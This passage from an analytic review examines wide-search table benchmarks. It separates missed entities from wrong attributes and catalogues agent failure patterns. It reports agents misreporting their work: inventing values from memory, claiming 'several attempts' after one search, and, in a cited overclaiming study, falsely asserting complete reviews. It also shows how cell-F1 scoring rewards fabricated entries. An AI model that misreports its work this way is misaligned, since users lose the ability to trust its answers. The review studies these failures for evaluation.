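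In the abstract, Wong and colleagues give a much higher human figure: several people who have enough time and check one another's work can achieve a success rate of nearly 100%. The paper reports no experiment that measured this, and the only support is its description of how annotators made and cross-checked the reference tables.

That account shows that teams can produce tables they accept as correct. It cannot be used to measure their success rate, because the table a team finally agrees on becomes the reference. The team would score 100% against it even if everyone had missed the same row.

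A real test would give the questions to a new team that had not seen the reference tables, let its members check one another's work, and then score the result. The team might well do much better than individuals, since one person's missed row or copying error is often easy for another to spot. Someone would need to check the sources wherever the new table differed from the reference and decide which was right. Without that step, a low score could be due to the new team's mistakes or to errors in the reference tables. Errors in the reference tables could also explain some of the sixteen tables on which individuals failed.

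## Missed entities against wrong attributes

A failed table may lack some qualifying entities, include entities that don't qualify, or give wrong values for entities it correctly lists. The two main studies disagree about which error limits agents most. Wong and colleagues name "inadequate recall" as the primary bottleneck on WideSearch, meaning that agents collect too little. Jeong finds that agents on Ko-WideSearch recover most of the entities but fail to complete their rows. Which error is larger matters because the two need different fixes, as the example of Agents A and B showed.

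### Counting the faulty rows

As before, *r* is the number of rows in the reference table, *a* the number returned and *c* the number fully right. Splitting the errors takes one more count, *f*, the number of returned rows whose key matches a reference row. Then:

- missed entities = *r* − *f*
- wrongly added rows = *a* − *f*
- found entities with at least one wrong cell = *f* − *c*

The provincial election task has 34 rows. Suppose an agent returns 32 rows, and 30 of them match entities in the reference table, but only 18 of those are fully correct. The agent has missed 4 entities, added 2 extra rows, and got at least one attribute wrong in 12 rows. Its row precision is 18/32, or 56%, and its row recall is 18/34, or 53%.

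A different agent could return 32 rows, of which 20 match and 18 are fully right. Its row precision and recall would be the same, but it would have missed 14 entities, added 12 rows that don't match, and made attribute errors in only 2 of the matching rows. Row scores therefore can't distinguish missed entities from wrong attributes without *f*, the number of entities found.

The standard WideSearch scores do not include *f*. EvalScope's *wide search* documentation lists seven measures: whole-table success, and precision, recall and F1 for both rows and cells. The scoring program already matches rows, so it could report membership with almost no extra computation.

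Even with *f*, some failures are hard to classify. An agent that returns no readable table counts as missing every row, even if it found some of the entities. A blank cell in a found row counts as a wrong attribute, although the agent collected too little. In one of Jeong's examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed all eight Korean metropolitan cities but left every population blank, so its row F1 was zero despite perfect membership.

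### Precision and recall on WideSearch

All 17 systems that Wong and colleagues tested had lower recall than precision, for rows and for cells, in both English and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4, working as a single agent, had 67.4% precision and 55.3% recall on cells, and 36.5% precision and 30.5% recall on rows.

The ratio of recall (*c*/*r*) to precision (*c*/*a*) is *a*/*r*, so it depends only on how many rows or cells the agent returned relative to the number required. Claude Sonnet 4 returned roughly four-fifths as many as the tasks required (55.3/67.4 = 82% for cells and 30.5/36.5 = 84% for rows).

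This calculation is approximate because the identity is exact only for a single table. Across many tasks, the ratio of the two averages gives more weight to tables with high precision and none to tables with nothing correct. If the reasoning is sound, the row and cell ratios should still roughly agree, and they differ by no more than four percentage points for every system.

| Model | Single agent: cell precision / recall | Implied length | Multi-agent: cell precision / recall | Implied length |
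|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 67.4 / 55.3 | 82% | 68.6 / 60.5 | 88% |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.8 / 49.8 | 79% | 67.2 / 54.5 | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 65.1 / 51.3 | 79% | 69.2 / 58.8 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.0 / 48.0 | 76% | 66.6 / 54.8 | 82% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 (thinking) | 60.8 / 44.9 | 74% | 64.5 / 51.9 | 80% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 (non-thinking) | 64.6 / 45.2 | 70% | 67.4 / 49.4 | 73% |
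| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3 / 37.2 | 65% | 57.1 / 41.0 | 72% |

The implied lengths for the commercial assistants were similar, from about 72% for o3 to 84% for Gemini.

So the agents returned too few rows. But the relative gap between precision and recall can't show that missing rows were the main problem, because attribute errors don't affect it. A wrong cell lowers *c*, which lowers precision and recall in the same proportion. If an agent returned the right number of rows but made an error in each one, its row precision and recall would both be zero.

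Claude Sonnet 4's row precision was 36.5%, so nearly two-thirds of the rows it returned were not fully right. For every 100 rows required, it returned about 84, of which about 30 were fully right and 53 either didn't belong in the table or had a wrong cell. It missed at least 16 of every 100 required entities, and more if some of the returned rows didn't belong.

A cell earns credit only if its row matches one in the reference, so the agent must have found at least 55.3% of the entities, the share of cells it got right. It therefore missed between 16 and 45 of every 100 entities, and found another 25 to 53 but got at least one attribute wrong for each. Both errors were large, and it's impossible to tell from these scores alone which was larger.

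### A direct count on WideSearch

*Table-as-Search* reports precision and recall for the entities themselves for one model, Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking. As a single agent, the model had 75.5% precision and 56.0% recall on entities, but only 31.0% precision and 23.6% recall on complete rows.

Every recall figure is a share of the required rows, so subtracting one from another separates the entities an agent missed from those it found but recorded with errors. The single agent found 56.0% of the entities and completed 23.6% of the rows, so another 32.4% of the rows had the right entity but at least one error. The next table gives the same breakdown for the multi-agent version and the paper's own system. Its last column is an estimate from the ratio of recall to precision.

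| Claude Sonnet 4 (no thinking), per 100 required rows | Fully right | Found, with a wrong cell | Missed | Wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 32 | 44 | 18 |
| Multi-agent | 32 | 32 | 36 | 18 |
| *Table-as-Search* system | 34 | 38 | 28 | 13 |

For the single agent, missed entities were the larger problem, as Wong and colleagues concluded. The multi-agent version lost almost as many rows to wrong cells as to missed entities, and the third system lost more to wrong cells than to missed entities. The third system found 16 more entities per 100 than the single agent but completed only about 11 more rows, so about 5 more rows per 100 had the right entity but a wrong attribute.

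The paper also suggests that one type of error can increase much more than the other. On a subset of 50 WideSearch tasks, the team kept the planning model fixed and replaced the model that carried out the searches, Qwen3-Max, with a much smaller one. Membership F1 fell from 66.9% to 63.6%, while row F1 fell from 38.5% to 16.9%. The smaller model could still help list the entities but was far worse at completing their rows.

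These results have some weaknesses. They come from the team that built the best-scoring system. The paper also gives an average of 274.8 cells per WideSearch question, well below both averages reported elsewhere, so it may describe a smaller set of tables. Finally, an unreadable answer counts as missing every entity. If single agents returned more unreadable answers, the count of 44 missed rows understates how well they searched.

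### Membership and complete rows on Ko-WideSearch

The newer models on Ko-WideSearch had much less trouble finding entities. GPT-5.5 had a membership F1 of 92.8% but a row F1 of 53.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher on membership F1 and slightly lower on row F1.

| System | Readable tables (%) | Membership F1 | Attribute F1 in matched rows | Row F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2 | 92.8 | 74.3 | 53.7 |
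| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 75.6 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.3 | 80.4 | 63.9 | 45.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.2 | 61.7 | 45.6 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.2 | 82.3 | 55.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38.6 | 32.4 | 22.2 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.4 | 66.6 | 26.6 | 15.9 |

Jeong reran three systems on a subset of tasks with more detailed scoring and found that set precision and recall were balanced, at 85% and 86% for GPT-5.5 and 71% for both with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Unlike the agents on WideSearch, these agents were not returning short tables. Their row precision and recall were also close, between 25% and 37% across the three systems. These scores are all well below GPT-5.5's on the full benchmark, so the subset was probably harder.

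If precision and recall are about equal across all 228 tasks, F1 can be used as an estimate of recall. On that assumption, for every 100 rows required, GPT-5.5 completed about 54 correctly, found the entity but got an attribute wrong in 39, and missed the entity in 7.

Much of GLM-5.1's and Qwen3.6-35B's apparent failure to find entities was a failure to return a readable table. GLM-5.1 returned one on only 66.2% of tasks, which helps explain why it appears to miss over a third of the entities. On those tasks, its membership F1 averaged about 93% and its row F1 about 51%, close to the best systems. Qwen3.6-35B's membership F1 rises from 32.4% to about 84% when only tasks with readable tables are counted. The tasks on which these models returned readable tables may have been easier than the rest.

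Jeong also sorted the tasks of ten systems by the first stage at which each task failed. A task fails at the table stage if the answer is unreadable, at the set stage if membership F1 is below 90%, and at the cell stage if F1 reaches 90% but the table still isn't perfect. Claude Opus 4.7 failed at the set stage on 18% of tasks and at the cell stage on 66%, and solved the remaining 16%. The capable systems failed at the cell stage on 56–66% of tasks. GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-Chat, two of the weakest systems, failed at the set stage on 46–52%. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no readable table on 24%.

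The 90% threshold lets an agent pass the set stage with rows missing. An agent that lists eight of the nine low-cost airlines and leaves out Aero K has a membership F1 of 2 × 8 / (8 + 9), or 94%, so it passes. Because the table still isn't solved, this apparently counts as a cell failure, even if every cell the agent returned is right. On the 34-row election table, an agent could miss six rows and still pass. Some of the 66% may therefore be tables with missing rows, although Claude Opus 4.7's high membership score suggests that most had wrong attributes.

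Assigning each task to its first failure has the opposite effect for weak models, because wrong attributes in a table that failed at the set stage are not counted. Out of every 100 rows, GPT-5.4-nano missed about 33 and found about 51 with a wrong attribute, so even for this model, wrong attributes affected more rows than missed entities did.

### Which attributes go wrong

For the same three instrumented systems, Jeong broke down attribute accuracy by the type of value:

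| Type of cell | Pooled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Date | 58 |
| Name | 56 |
| Number | 55 |
| Choice from a fixed list | 51 |
| Free text | 49 |

Agents did worst on free text, and Jeong concludes that the difficulty lies in finding the right value rather than formatting it. But free text was only nine points worse than dates, the easiest type, and even dates were wrong or missing 42% of the time, so free text can't be the main reason that rows fail.

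The scoring rules may also account for part of the spread, because they are stricter with free text than with names and dates. In one example, GPT-5.5 listed all twelve cast members from a season of the dating show *I am SOLO*, but seven rows failed. In the column for whether each person had children, it gave the number of children where the reference had "yes". It also gave "Seoul" where the reference had "Seoul, Korea". A judge model reviewed the rejected cells and found that only one, a location, was actually different. The wider recheck raised row F1 by at most 4.9 points, so such cases explain a small part of the gap between entities found and rows completed.

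One mistake can also spoil a whole column. *SGR-Bench* groups agents' answers by type of error and gives mean scores for each group. In 43 answers, the agent used the wrong definition or decision rule for a field. These answers had a mean cell F1 of 52.5% but a mean row F1 of 7.3%, because almost every row contained the misunderstood field. In 58 answers, the agent drifted to the wrong scope of search, and the two scores were closer, at 38.7% and 19.2%.

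The number of wrong rows doesn't reliably show how many separate mistakes an agent made. If an agent reads "vote share" as a share of all eligible voters, it can get all 34 rows of the election table wrong, and correcting that one definition could fix them all. Similarly, an agent can miss many entities by overlooking the page that lists them.

### Table width and set size

Jeong finds that wider tables and two-part keys make the task harder, but larger sets do not. The published averages across the twenty systems can help examine why. They are given for each difficulty tier and separately for the 27 tables whose whole answer fits on one web page. All 27 are in the easy tier, so removing them from the easy average leaves an average for the 89 easy tables whose values are spread over several pages.

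| Tables | Membership F1 | Attribute F1 in matched rows | Row F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one page | 86.9 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Easy, several pages | 77.0 | 52.9 | 38.4 |
| Medium, several pages | 72.2 | 51.3 | 30.2 |
| Hard, several pages | 73.1 | 51.0 | 23.4 |

Among tables that need several pages, attribute F1 falls by only two points from easy to hard, while row F1 falls by 15. An attribute in a wide table is thus about as hard to fill as one in a narrow table, but the agent has to get more of them right to complete the row. Dropping two columns would probably give a user many more complete rows.

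Attribute accuracy drops mainly between tables that fit on one page and tables that don't. Within the easy tier, the difference is about 16 points for attributes and 22 for complete rows. The one-page tables may also cover simpler or better-documented subjects, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference.

The tiers don't separate the effect of width from that of a two-part key, because hard tables have both. Reporting results separately for medium tables that are wide and medium tables with a two-part key would show which matters more. The two-part key doesn't seem to make entities harder to find, since membership F1 is slightly higher on hard tables than on medium ones. Most hard tables are about sports seasons, where an agent can work through the teams one by one.

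The finding on set size is based on row F1, which hardly varied with the number of rows. That result doesn't directly show whether agents miss more entities in larger sets, because Jeong doesn't report membership scores by set size.

On WideSearch, agents appear to do worse on larger tables. *Table-as-Search* divided 50 tasks into five groups by table size and found that the ordinary agents' scores fell by more than 30% on large tables. This is weak evidence about the effect of the number of entities, because each group had only around ten tasks and size combined rows and columns. The results by language also suggest that size matters. All 17 systems in the 2025 tests returned a smaller share of the required cells in Chinese, where the tables are about twice as large as in English. Claude Sonnet 4's tables had about 85% of the required number of rows in English and 78% in Chinese, while its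 row precision was almost the same in both.

### Finding the topic and finding the rows

The DeepWideSearch results of Lan and colleagues separate identifying the hidden entity (core entity accuracy) from listing the rows (membership F1). These are the averages over eight combinations of agent system and model:

| Tasks | Core entity accuracy | Membership F1 | Row F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from WideSearch | 88.4 | 44.1 | 15.6 |
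| Built from deep-search questions | 33.9 | 13.8 | 3.3 |

On the tasks adapted from WideSearch, agents usually worked out what the table was about, but their membership F1 was still only 44.1%. Most of their errors in selecting rows therefore came after that step.

Results on the tasks built from deep-search questions look very different, mostly because agents so often had the wrong topic. If we assume that a table about the wrong entity has no correct rows, dividing membership F1 by core entity accuracy gives the average membership F1 when the agent had the right topic. That average is about 41% on these tasks and 50% on the tasks adapted from WideSearch. The true averages are probably a little lower, because a table about the wrong entity may sometimes contain a correct row by chance. On both sets, agents had serious difficulty listing the rows even when they had the right topic.

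Identifying the core entity more often did not reliably lead to better lists. WebSailor raised GPT-5's core entity accuracy by 15.9 points over the same model without tools, but its membership F1 by only 5.5 points. With Smolagents, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the core entity more often than it did without tools, yet its membership F1 fell from 32.6% to 21.6%. Some of these losses came from invalid tables, incorrect tool calls and unfinished answers rather than from searching. These failures affected between 16% and 24% of cases, depending on the model.

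### Why the benchmarks disagree

The disagreement comes partly from the use of different measures. Wong and colleagues compare recall with precision, while Jeong compares entities found with rows completed. Both problems can also occur together, as on WideSearch, where agents returned tables that were too short and had errors in most of their rows.

The results still differ when the same measures are used, mainly in how many entities the models missed. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 28% to 44% of entities on WideSearch, depending on the system it ran in, while GPT-5.5 missed about 7% on Ko-WideSearch. The gap was smaller for the rows whose entity they had found. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 42% to 50% of those rows, and GPT-5.5 completed about 58%.

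Results on the two benchmarks were closer still for single attributes. In the rows that Claude Sonnet 4 found on WideSearch, about 80% of cells were right. That figure includes the key, which is right in any matched row, so in a six-column table with one key it would mean about 76% accuracy on the attributes. GPT-5.5 scored a similar 74.3% on Ko-WideSearch. The results therefore differ mostly in how many entities the agents missed. GPT-5.5 is presumably better at filling in attributes than Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model, so Ko-WideSearch probably has harder attributes or scores them more strictly.

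Newer models are a likely reason for the fall in missed entities. OpenRouter's test of GPT-5.6 Sol on WideSearch in August 2026 measured a cell F1 of 84.0%. A cell counts only if its row matches, so membership F1 must have been at least as high. Claude Sonnet 4's membership F1 was 61.3% as a single agent and 74.7% in the best system tested in *Table-as-Search*. The newer agent evidently found many more of the entities on the same benchmark.

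The newer agents may also have searched more for each row. Claude Sonnet 4 made about 12 tool calls per WideSearch task as a single agent in 2025. On Ko-WideSearch, GPT-5.5 made 33 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 26, for tables averaging only 19 rows. More calls did not produce better scores within Ko-WideSearch, and some of the weakest systems searched most. But a dozen calls may be too few for a table with hundreds of rows.

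The choice of tables also makes missed entities less likely on Ko-WideSearch. Its sets have only 8 to 46 rows, and its pipeline rejected sets for which two agents' lists differed too much, a filter WideSearch did not have. This probably explains some of the difference between the benchmarks, but not all, because weak models still missed many entities on Ko-WideSearch. GPT-5.4-nano missed about a third of the entities, although it returned a readable table on 93% of tasks.

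Language is a weaker explanation, because Ko-WideSearch had fewer missed entities than WideSearch. It should have had more if searching in Korean made entities harder to find. The shorter tables in Chinese could be due to the language or to the larger number of cells, and these results can't separate the two.

Running the same agents on both benchmarks would largely show whether the model or the tables explain the difference in missed entities. No published comparison tests GPT-5.5 on WideSearch and Claude Sonnet 4 on Ko-WideSearch with the same tools, search budget and scoring rules. If GPT-5.5 also missed about 7 entities in 100 on WideSearch, the improvement would be due to the model, but if it missed 30, the difference would be due to the tables. Comparing WideSearch tables of 8 to 46 rows with longer ones that have the same number of columns could then test the effect of row count.

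A further test could give the agent the complete key column and ask only for the attributes. Row F1 would then reflect only attribute errors. The difference between this score and the agent's normal row F1 would show how many complete rows it loses by missing entities.

Some of the work needs no new searches. Anyone who has kept the agents' WideSearch answers could rerun the scoring program and record *r*, *a*, *f* and *c* for each table, counting unreadable answers separately. That would give the number of missed, added and spoiled rows for all 17 of the 2025 systems, whereas a direct count now exists for only one model.

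## What agents do when they leave gaps or errors

An agent can get the same cell wrong because it never ran a search, misread a page or made up a figure. The scores do not distinguish these causes, but the agent's log often shows which one occurred, because it records the queries, the pages opened and some of the model's reasoning. Wong and colleagues read such logs and identified four failures of planning and judgement on WideSearch, along with several simpler breakdowns. They illustrate each of the four with a run by Gemini 2.5 Pro working as a single agent.

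### Four runs on WideSearch

The university task requires 25 rows, for the top five universities in each of five subject areas as ranked by the British company QS. Wong and colleagues print it with eight columns: subject, university, three rankings, website, application deadline and application fee. The agent ran six searches, one for the five subject areas in general and one for the top universities in each. It never searched for the two overall rankings, websites, deadlines or fees, which make up five of the eight columns.

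Wong and colleagues call this incomplete query decomposition, meaning that the agent did not break the request down into all the searches it needed. They say the answer had "significant information gaps", so the result was probably a full list of universities with many empty cells, which is enough to spoil every row. The same failure can also leave out whole rows. In the GPA task, an agent that planned searches for the Ivy League but not the Group of Eight would miss half the table.

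The run on annual GDP growth in the countries of sub-Saharan Africa from 2022 to 2024 ended much sooner. The agent made one broad query and opened one page, the World Bank's page for this indicator, which was set to the regional total. The country figures were probably easy to reach from there, but the agent apologised and returned no table. It wrote that it had failed "after several attempts", although the printed log has only one query and one page.

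*SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific search tasks, describes an agent that gave up just as early but drew a stronger conclusion. It was looking for mutations in a particular gene linked to amyloid deposits in the brain. When the first page of results had no direct match, it concluded that no such evidence existed, whereas the growth agent said only that it had not found the figures.

In the GPA task, the agent got a cell wrong by using another university's requirement. It searched for Harvard's GPA requirement for a master's in civil engineering, and one result was an admissions page with a minimum of 3.0 out of 4.0. The page's address, cive.uh.edu, indicated that it belonged to the University of Houston, but the agent entered 3.0/4.0 for Harvard. Scoring can miss this kind of error because the program compares only values. Since 3.0 is a common minimum, a figure copied from the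 wrong university would count as correct if it happened to match.

Gemini may have been more likely to make this mistake because it worked mostly from search summaries, which give a figure with little of the surrounding text. As a single agent, it averaged 7.5 searches per task but opened only 1.6 pages.

The cell for the Everglades entrance fee is also wrong. After its search found nothing, the agent filled in $15 from the model's memory. That may be an old price rather than an invented one, but it would still mislead a user who wanted the June 2025 fee.

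Wong and colleagues present these failures as reasons why agents collect too little, but their four examples do more to explain errors in attributes than missing entities. One has empty cells, one has no table at all, and two have wrong cells, which lower precision as well as recall. None shows an agent returning a neat table that leaves out some of the qualifying entities.

### Runs that break down

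An agent may also fail for mechanical reasons, such as leaving out a required setting when it calls a search tool or calling a tool that does not exist. Wong and colleagues say such tool errors are among the most common failures. Other agents return a malformed table or no table at all, so they lose every row.

Agents also sometimes refuse to answer. Some treat the question as ambiguous and ask the user to narrow it down, while others say that the answer is too long for one reply. Both kinds of refusal score zero. A user could resolve the first kind by replying, but the benchmark has no second turn. To prevent it, several of the DeepWideSearch questions that Lan and colleagues print include an instruction not to ask any questions.

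A long search can overflow the context window because every query and page summary adds text, and a task with many rows needs many of them. Lan and colleagues report that this happened in 24.96% of cases on DeepWideSearch, but they do not say how the rate varied between agents.

In one example, the agent had to list the Chinese women's volleyball team's results and players for every major competition during Lang Ping's two terms as head coach. When it reached the limit, it was told to stop using tools and give "the most likely answer" based on what it had. This makes the resulting errors hard to predict, because the agent can either leave out the competitions it has not reached, which creates missing rows, or fill them in from memory, which risks wrong cells. The wording encourages filling them in. An instruction to mark unfinished rows would have let readers distinguish what the agent had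 found from what it was guessing.

Jeong found a more extreme case, in which Qwen3.6-35B made 947 tool calls on one Ko-WideSearch task and still returned prose instead of a table. Across all twenty systems, 90% of runs on easy tasks produced a readable table, compared with about 85% on medium and hard ones, so wider tables seem a little harder to write out as well as to research.

### Empty tables and tables from memory

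Besides context overflow, Lan and colleagues name three failure patterns: lack of reflection, overreliance on internal knowledge, and insufficient retrieval. In the first, an agent meets an obstacle, decides the task is impossible and returns an empty table, which is close to what happened in the GDP run.

One of their examples is the puzzle about Landau's student, where the date in the question appears to be wrong and an empty table was a reasonable answer. The other is a clearer failure. The agent had to list members of China's national academies at the country's top-rated mathematics departments, with their birth years and awards. It worked out that the subject was mathematics, but its tool calls went wrong. Instead of retrying the search, it reasoned that filling in the table without working searches would be speculation, and returned only the column headings. It could have listed the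 departments and the names it was sure of, since the instructions were to write "NA" in any cell it could not fill.

By contrast, an agent that relies on internal knowledge fills in the whole table with little or no searching. In the example, the agent identified Apple as the company in the question and then wrote its table of iPhones from memory, including storage sizes, launch prices under a carrier contract and each generation's main new feature. Its instructions were to leave prices and features blank if it could not verify them. Some of the remembered values may have been right, but the agent had no basis for telling the user which ones.

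This shortcut often lowers scores very little. On the tasks adapted from WideSearch, agents had an average cell F1 of 33.5%, against 38.0% for the same models without search tools, so an agent could skip the search altogether and still score about as well as one that tried. The agents' average includes runs that broke down, so it does not show that searching made the facts worse.

Insufficient retrieval, which lies between these two, occurs when the agent finds a promising page but never opens it, or opens it and receives a summary that omits what it needs. In the task about China's 85 national tourist resorts, the agent searched for the list, got ten results and moved on to writing its answer. Lan and colleagues say it never received the complete information on the pages. Of all the examples, this one leads most directly to missing rows, since a summary may name a few prominent resorts and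 omit the rest.

### How common each failure is

Neither study counts how often its patterns occur, except for context overflow. Lan and colleagues report a combined rate of 16% to 24%, depending on the model, for invalid tables, wrong tool calls and unfinished runs. This rate can't be added to the overflow rate because a run that overflowed may also have been unfinished.

The researchers identified these patterns by reading the logs themselves, and the patterns overlap. The Everglades run is an example of invention, but it could equally be one of giving up early, since the agent got an empty search result and did not try another approach. Fixing either fault would have prevented the error. Neither study reports having two people sort the same logs independently, which would show how often they agree.

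An error label can also be stronger than the evidence supports. For the discovery details of several planets, A.X-4.0 gave "2000 BC" and "Babylonian astronomers" where the reference had "ancient", and Jeong describes this as fabrication. Babylonian astronomers did observe the naked-eye planets, so these answers look more like false precision about a question with no good answer than outright fabrication.

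*AlphaEval* (2026) gives rough failure frequencies for newer models, though for research reports rather than tables. It analyzes about 130 results from different combinations of agents and models. For reports about recent AI developments, it attributes about 15% of failures to rigid searching and about 10% to confused attribution, in which a model finds the right papers but mixes up their details. It also describes models using outdated training data, without saying so, when they can't find current information, much as Gemini did with the Everglades fee.

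The same analysis suggests that whether a model gives up early depends partly on the task. GPT-5.2 made between 5 and 75 search attempts per task, and on some tasks it cited "tool limitations" and returned a template with placeholders. Claude Opus 4.6, in the same computing environment, more consistently tried 30 to 50 variations before writing. On Ko-WideSearch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made at least 30 tool calls on 91% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 40%. Stopping after a single query is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors these newer models still make, and they often enter a wrong value after searching at length.

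### What the user sees

Someone who asks for a table usually sees the answer but not the log, so the harm an error does depends partly on whether it is visible in the answer. The four answers below, one from WideSearch and three from Ko-WideSearch, all have a row F1 of zero.

| Task and system | What the user receives | What is visibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, Gemini 2.5 Pro | An apology and no table | The whole table is missing |
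| Metropolitan cities, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | All eight cities, with every population and six mayors blank | The blank cells |
| District populations, Solar-Open-2-preview | All 16 districts, with 14 wrong populations | Nothing |
| High-speed rail stations, GPT-5.4-mini | Two of nine stations and one that does not belong, with no distances | The missing distances, but not the seven missing stations |

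DeepSeek's table is the most useful of the four because its list of cities is correct and the user can look up the missing figures. Solar's table looks better but is harder to work with. Its wrong populations are plausible, according to Jeong, so the user would have to check all 16 to find the two correct ones. Solar still scores slightly higher because it earns credit for those two cells.

In a task about the swimmer Michael Phelps's medals, the multi-agent system *SearchOS-V1* nearly returned a table that looked complete but lacked about half the rows. It had filled every cell of a 16-row table, so its progress measure read 100%, but reports from its own search agents implied about 31 qualifying events. The system detected the mismatch and ended with 35 rows.

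Even "NA" can hide a gap. A user may take it to mean that the agent searched properly and the figure does not exist, even if the agent gave up after one query. The GPA task's phrase "no minimum GPA specified" can mislead more, because an agent that enters it after failing to open the right page is making a claim about the university that it hasn't checked. Separate entries for "the source gives no value" and "not found" would avoid the confusion, but the printed tasks provide only one.

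Several of the printed DeepWideSearch questions require the agent to output only the table, so it cannot warn the user about missing rows without disobeying. Jeong's format only requires the answer to end with the table, so a warning could come before it. The warning would not affect the score in either case, because the scoring program reads only the table.

The GDP task shows what can happen when guesses aren't penalised. An agent that listed every country and wrote "NA" in all three growth columns would have a cell F1 of about 25%, if key cells count and few of the reference values are "NA". An agent that invented every growth rate would get the same 25%, plus credit for any lucky guesses. The agent that apologised got zero. Training an agent to maximise cell F1 would therefore reward the answer that misleads the user most.

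### Whether agents admit to gaps

A benchmark can treat an honest gap differently from an invented value. *AgentHeal* (2026) tests how web agents respond when they cannot reach a page they need. It tells its judge model to classify an answer such as "I could not verify" as an abstention, never as a fabrication. Abstaining is acceptable only if the agent could not have reached another copy or version of the source. By that standard, the GDP apology would be honest but premature, because the World Bank publishes the country figures. To apply this rule to tables, someone would have to determine, for each empty cell, whether the agent could have found the value.

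The closest measurement of how often agents disclose incomplete work comes from software and document review. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report how they had scoped their review. The files fitted within each model's context window. The team then compared each agent's final report with its log. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

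Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 41% of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 4%. The files contained deliberately planted defects. Agents missed 58% of these in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32% in runs where they had opened every file.

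When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate work to sub-agents, the models covered more files. But when their reviews were still incomplete, the models failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This is a concern for table compilation, where a main agent often combines lists from several sub-agents and may not know what each one skipped.

These rates may not carry over to web tables. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. A file review also has a fixed list of what the agent should read, so the agent can know that it has skipped something. If an agent never came across the small airline Aero K and presented eight low-cost carriers as the full list, the list would be wrong, but the agent would not be misreporting its work. An agent whose notes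 mentioned 31 medals and whose table contained 16 would have had evidence of the gap and could have disclosed it.

No known 2026 study measures how often agents disclose missing rows in web-table tasks. Smyth and colleagues reviewed files themselves, but a paper they cite, by Ko and colleagues on "illusory completion" in search agents, may come closer to measuring this. Researchers could get much of the answer from existing benchmark logs. For each table, they could list the qualifying entities that appeared in the agent's search results but not in its final table, then check whether the agent said in its answer that the list was incomplete. They would need to count entities that never appeared in the results separately, since the agent may have had no reason to suspect they existed.

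## Agent designs tested on these tasks

Most attempts to improve on a single search agent divide the table among several agents. Wong and colleagues tested a simple version in which the main agent has a single agent's two tools and a third that creates sub-agents. The main agent writes an instruction for each sub-agent, the sub-agents search in parallel, and the main agent combines their reports. In the GPA task, it could create two sub-agents, one for each group of universities, or sixteen, one for each university.

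Each sub-agent has its own context window, so the pages one reads about Harvard don't take up space in the context of another researching Melbourne. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4 made about 12 tool calls per task before deciding to stop. With sub-agents, the total was about 39. Cell recall rose from 55.3% to 60.5%, and precision from 67.4% to 68.6%.

| Model | Tool calls per task, single → multi-agent | Change in cell precision (points) | Change in cell recall (points) |
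|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 11.6 → 39.2 | +1.2 | +5.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 19.0 → 43.0 | +4.4 | +4.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 → 37.6 | +4.0 | +7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.1 → 25.5 | +3.6 | +6.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 (thinking) | 23.2 → 58.8 | +3.7 | +7.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 (non-thinking) | 9.8 → 20.0 | +2.8 | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 → 18.8 | −0.2 | +3.8 |

Recall rose more than precision for every model, though only slightly more for o3. The agents therefore returned fuller tables, but the scores don't show whether they found more entities or got fewer cells wrong.

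*Table-as-Search* reports separate entity scores, which show that the multi-agent version raised entity recall from 56% to 64% with Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking. Cell recall divided by entity recall, a rough measure of cell accuracy in the found rows, was 80% for the single agent and 81% for the multi-agent version. Splitting the task therefore mainly helped with finding entities. It also raised the share of found rows that were completely right from 42% to 50%, so the wrong cells must have been concentrated in fewer rows.

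In the same paper, however, the multi-agent version did worse than the single agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. Membership F1 fell from 62.1% to 55.4% and cell F1 from 49.9% to 45.7%. This may be because a weaker model divides the task badly or loses rows when it merges the reports, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

If splitting helps because one agent can't handle the volume, it should help most on the largest tables. Comparing results by language is a rough test of this, since the Chinese tables are about twice as large as the English ones. Averaged over the seven models that Wong and colleagues tested, splitting raised cell F1 by 5.0 points in Chinese and 5.1 in English, and row F1 by 4.3 and 4.1. The gains were about the same on the larger tables, although the difference in language may hide some effect of size.

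The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the multi-agent structure from that of the extra searching. Four single-agent runs of Claude Sonnet 4 together use about 46 tool calls, slightly more than one multi-agent run. The best of the four had an average cell F1 of 66.7%, compared with 62.2% for an average multi-agent run. Picking the best run requires the reference table, but merging four ordinary tables might still work as well as dividing the task. A fairer test would merge the four tables without using the reference, or give a single agent the same number of calls as the multi-agent system and have it use them.

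### The unfinished table as a plan

*Table-as-Search* records the search in a database table that looks much like the final answer, with filled cells for what the agents have found and empty cells for what they still need. A main agent that keeps its plan in ordinary text has to work out both from a long record of searches.

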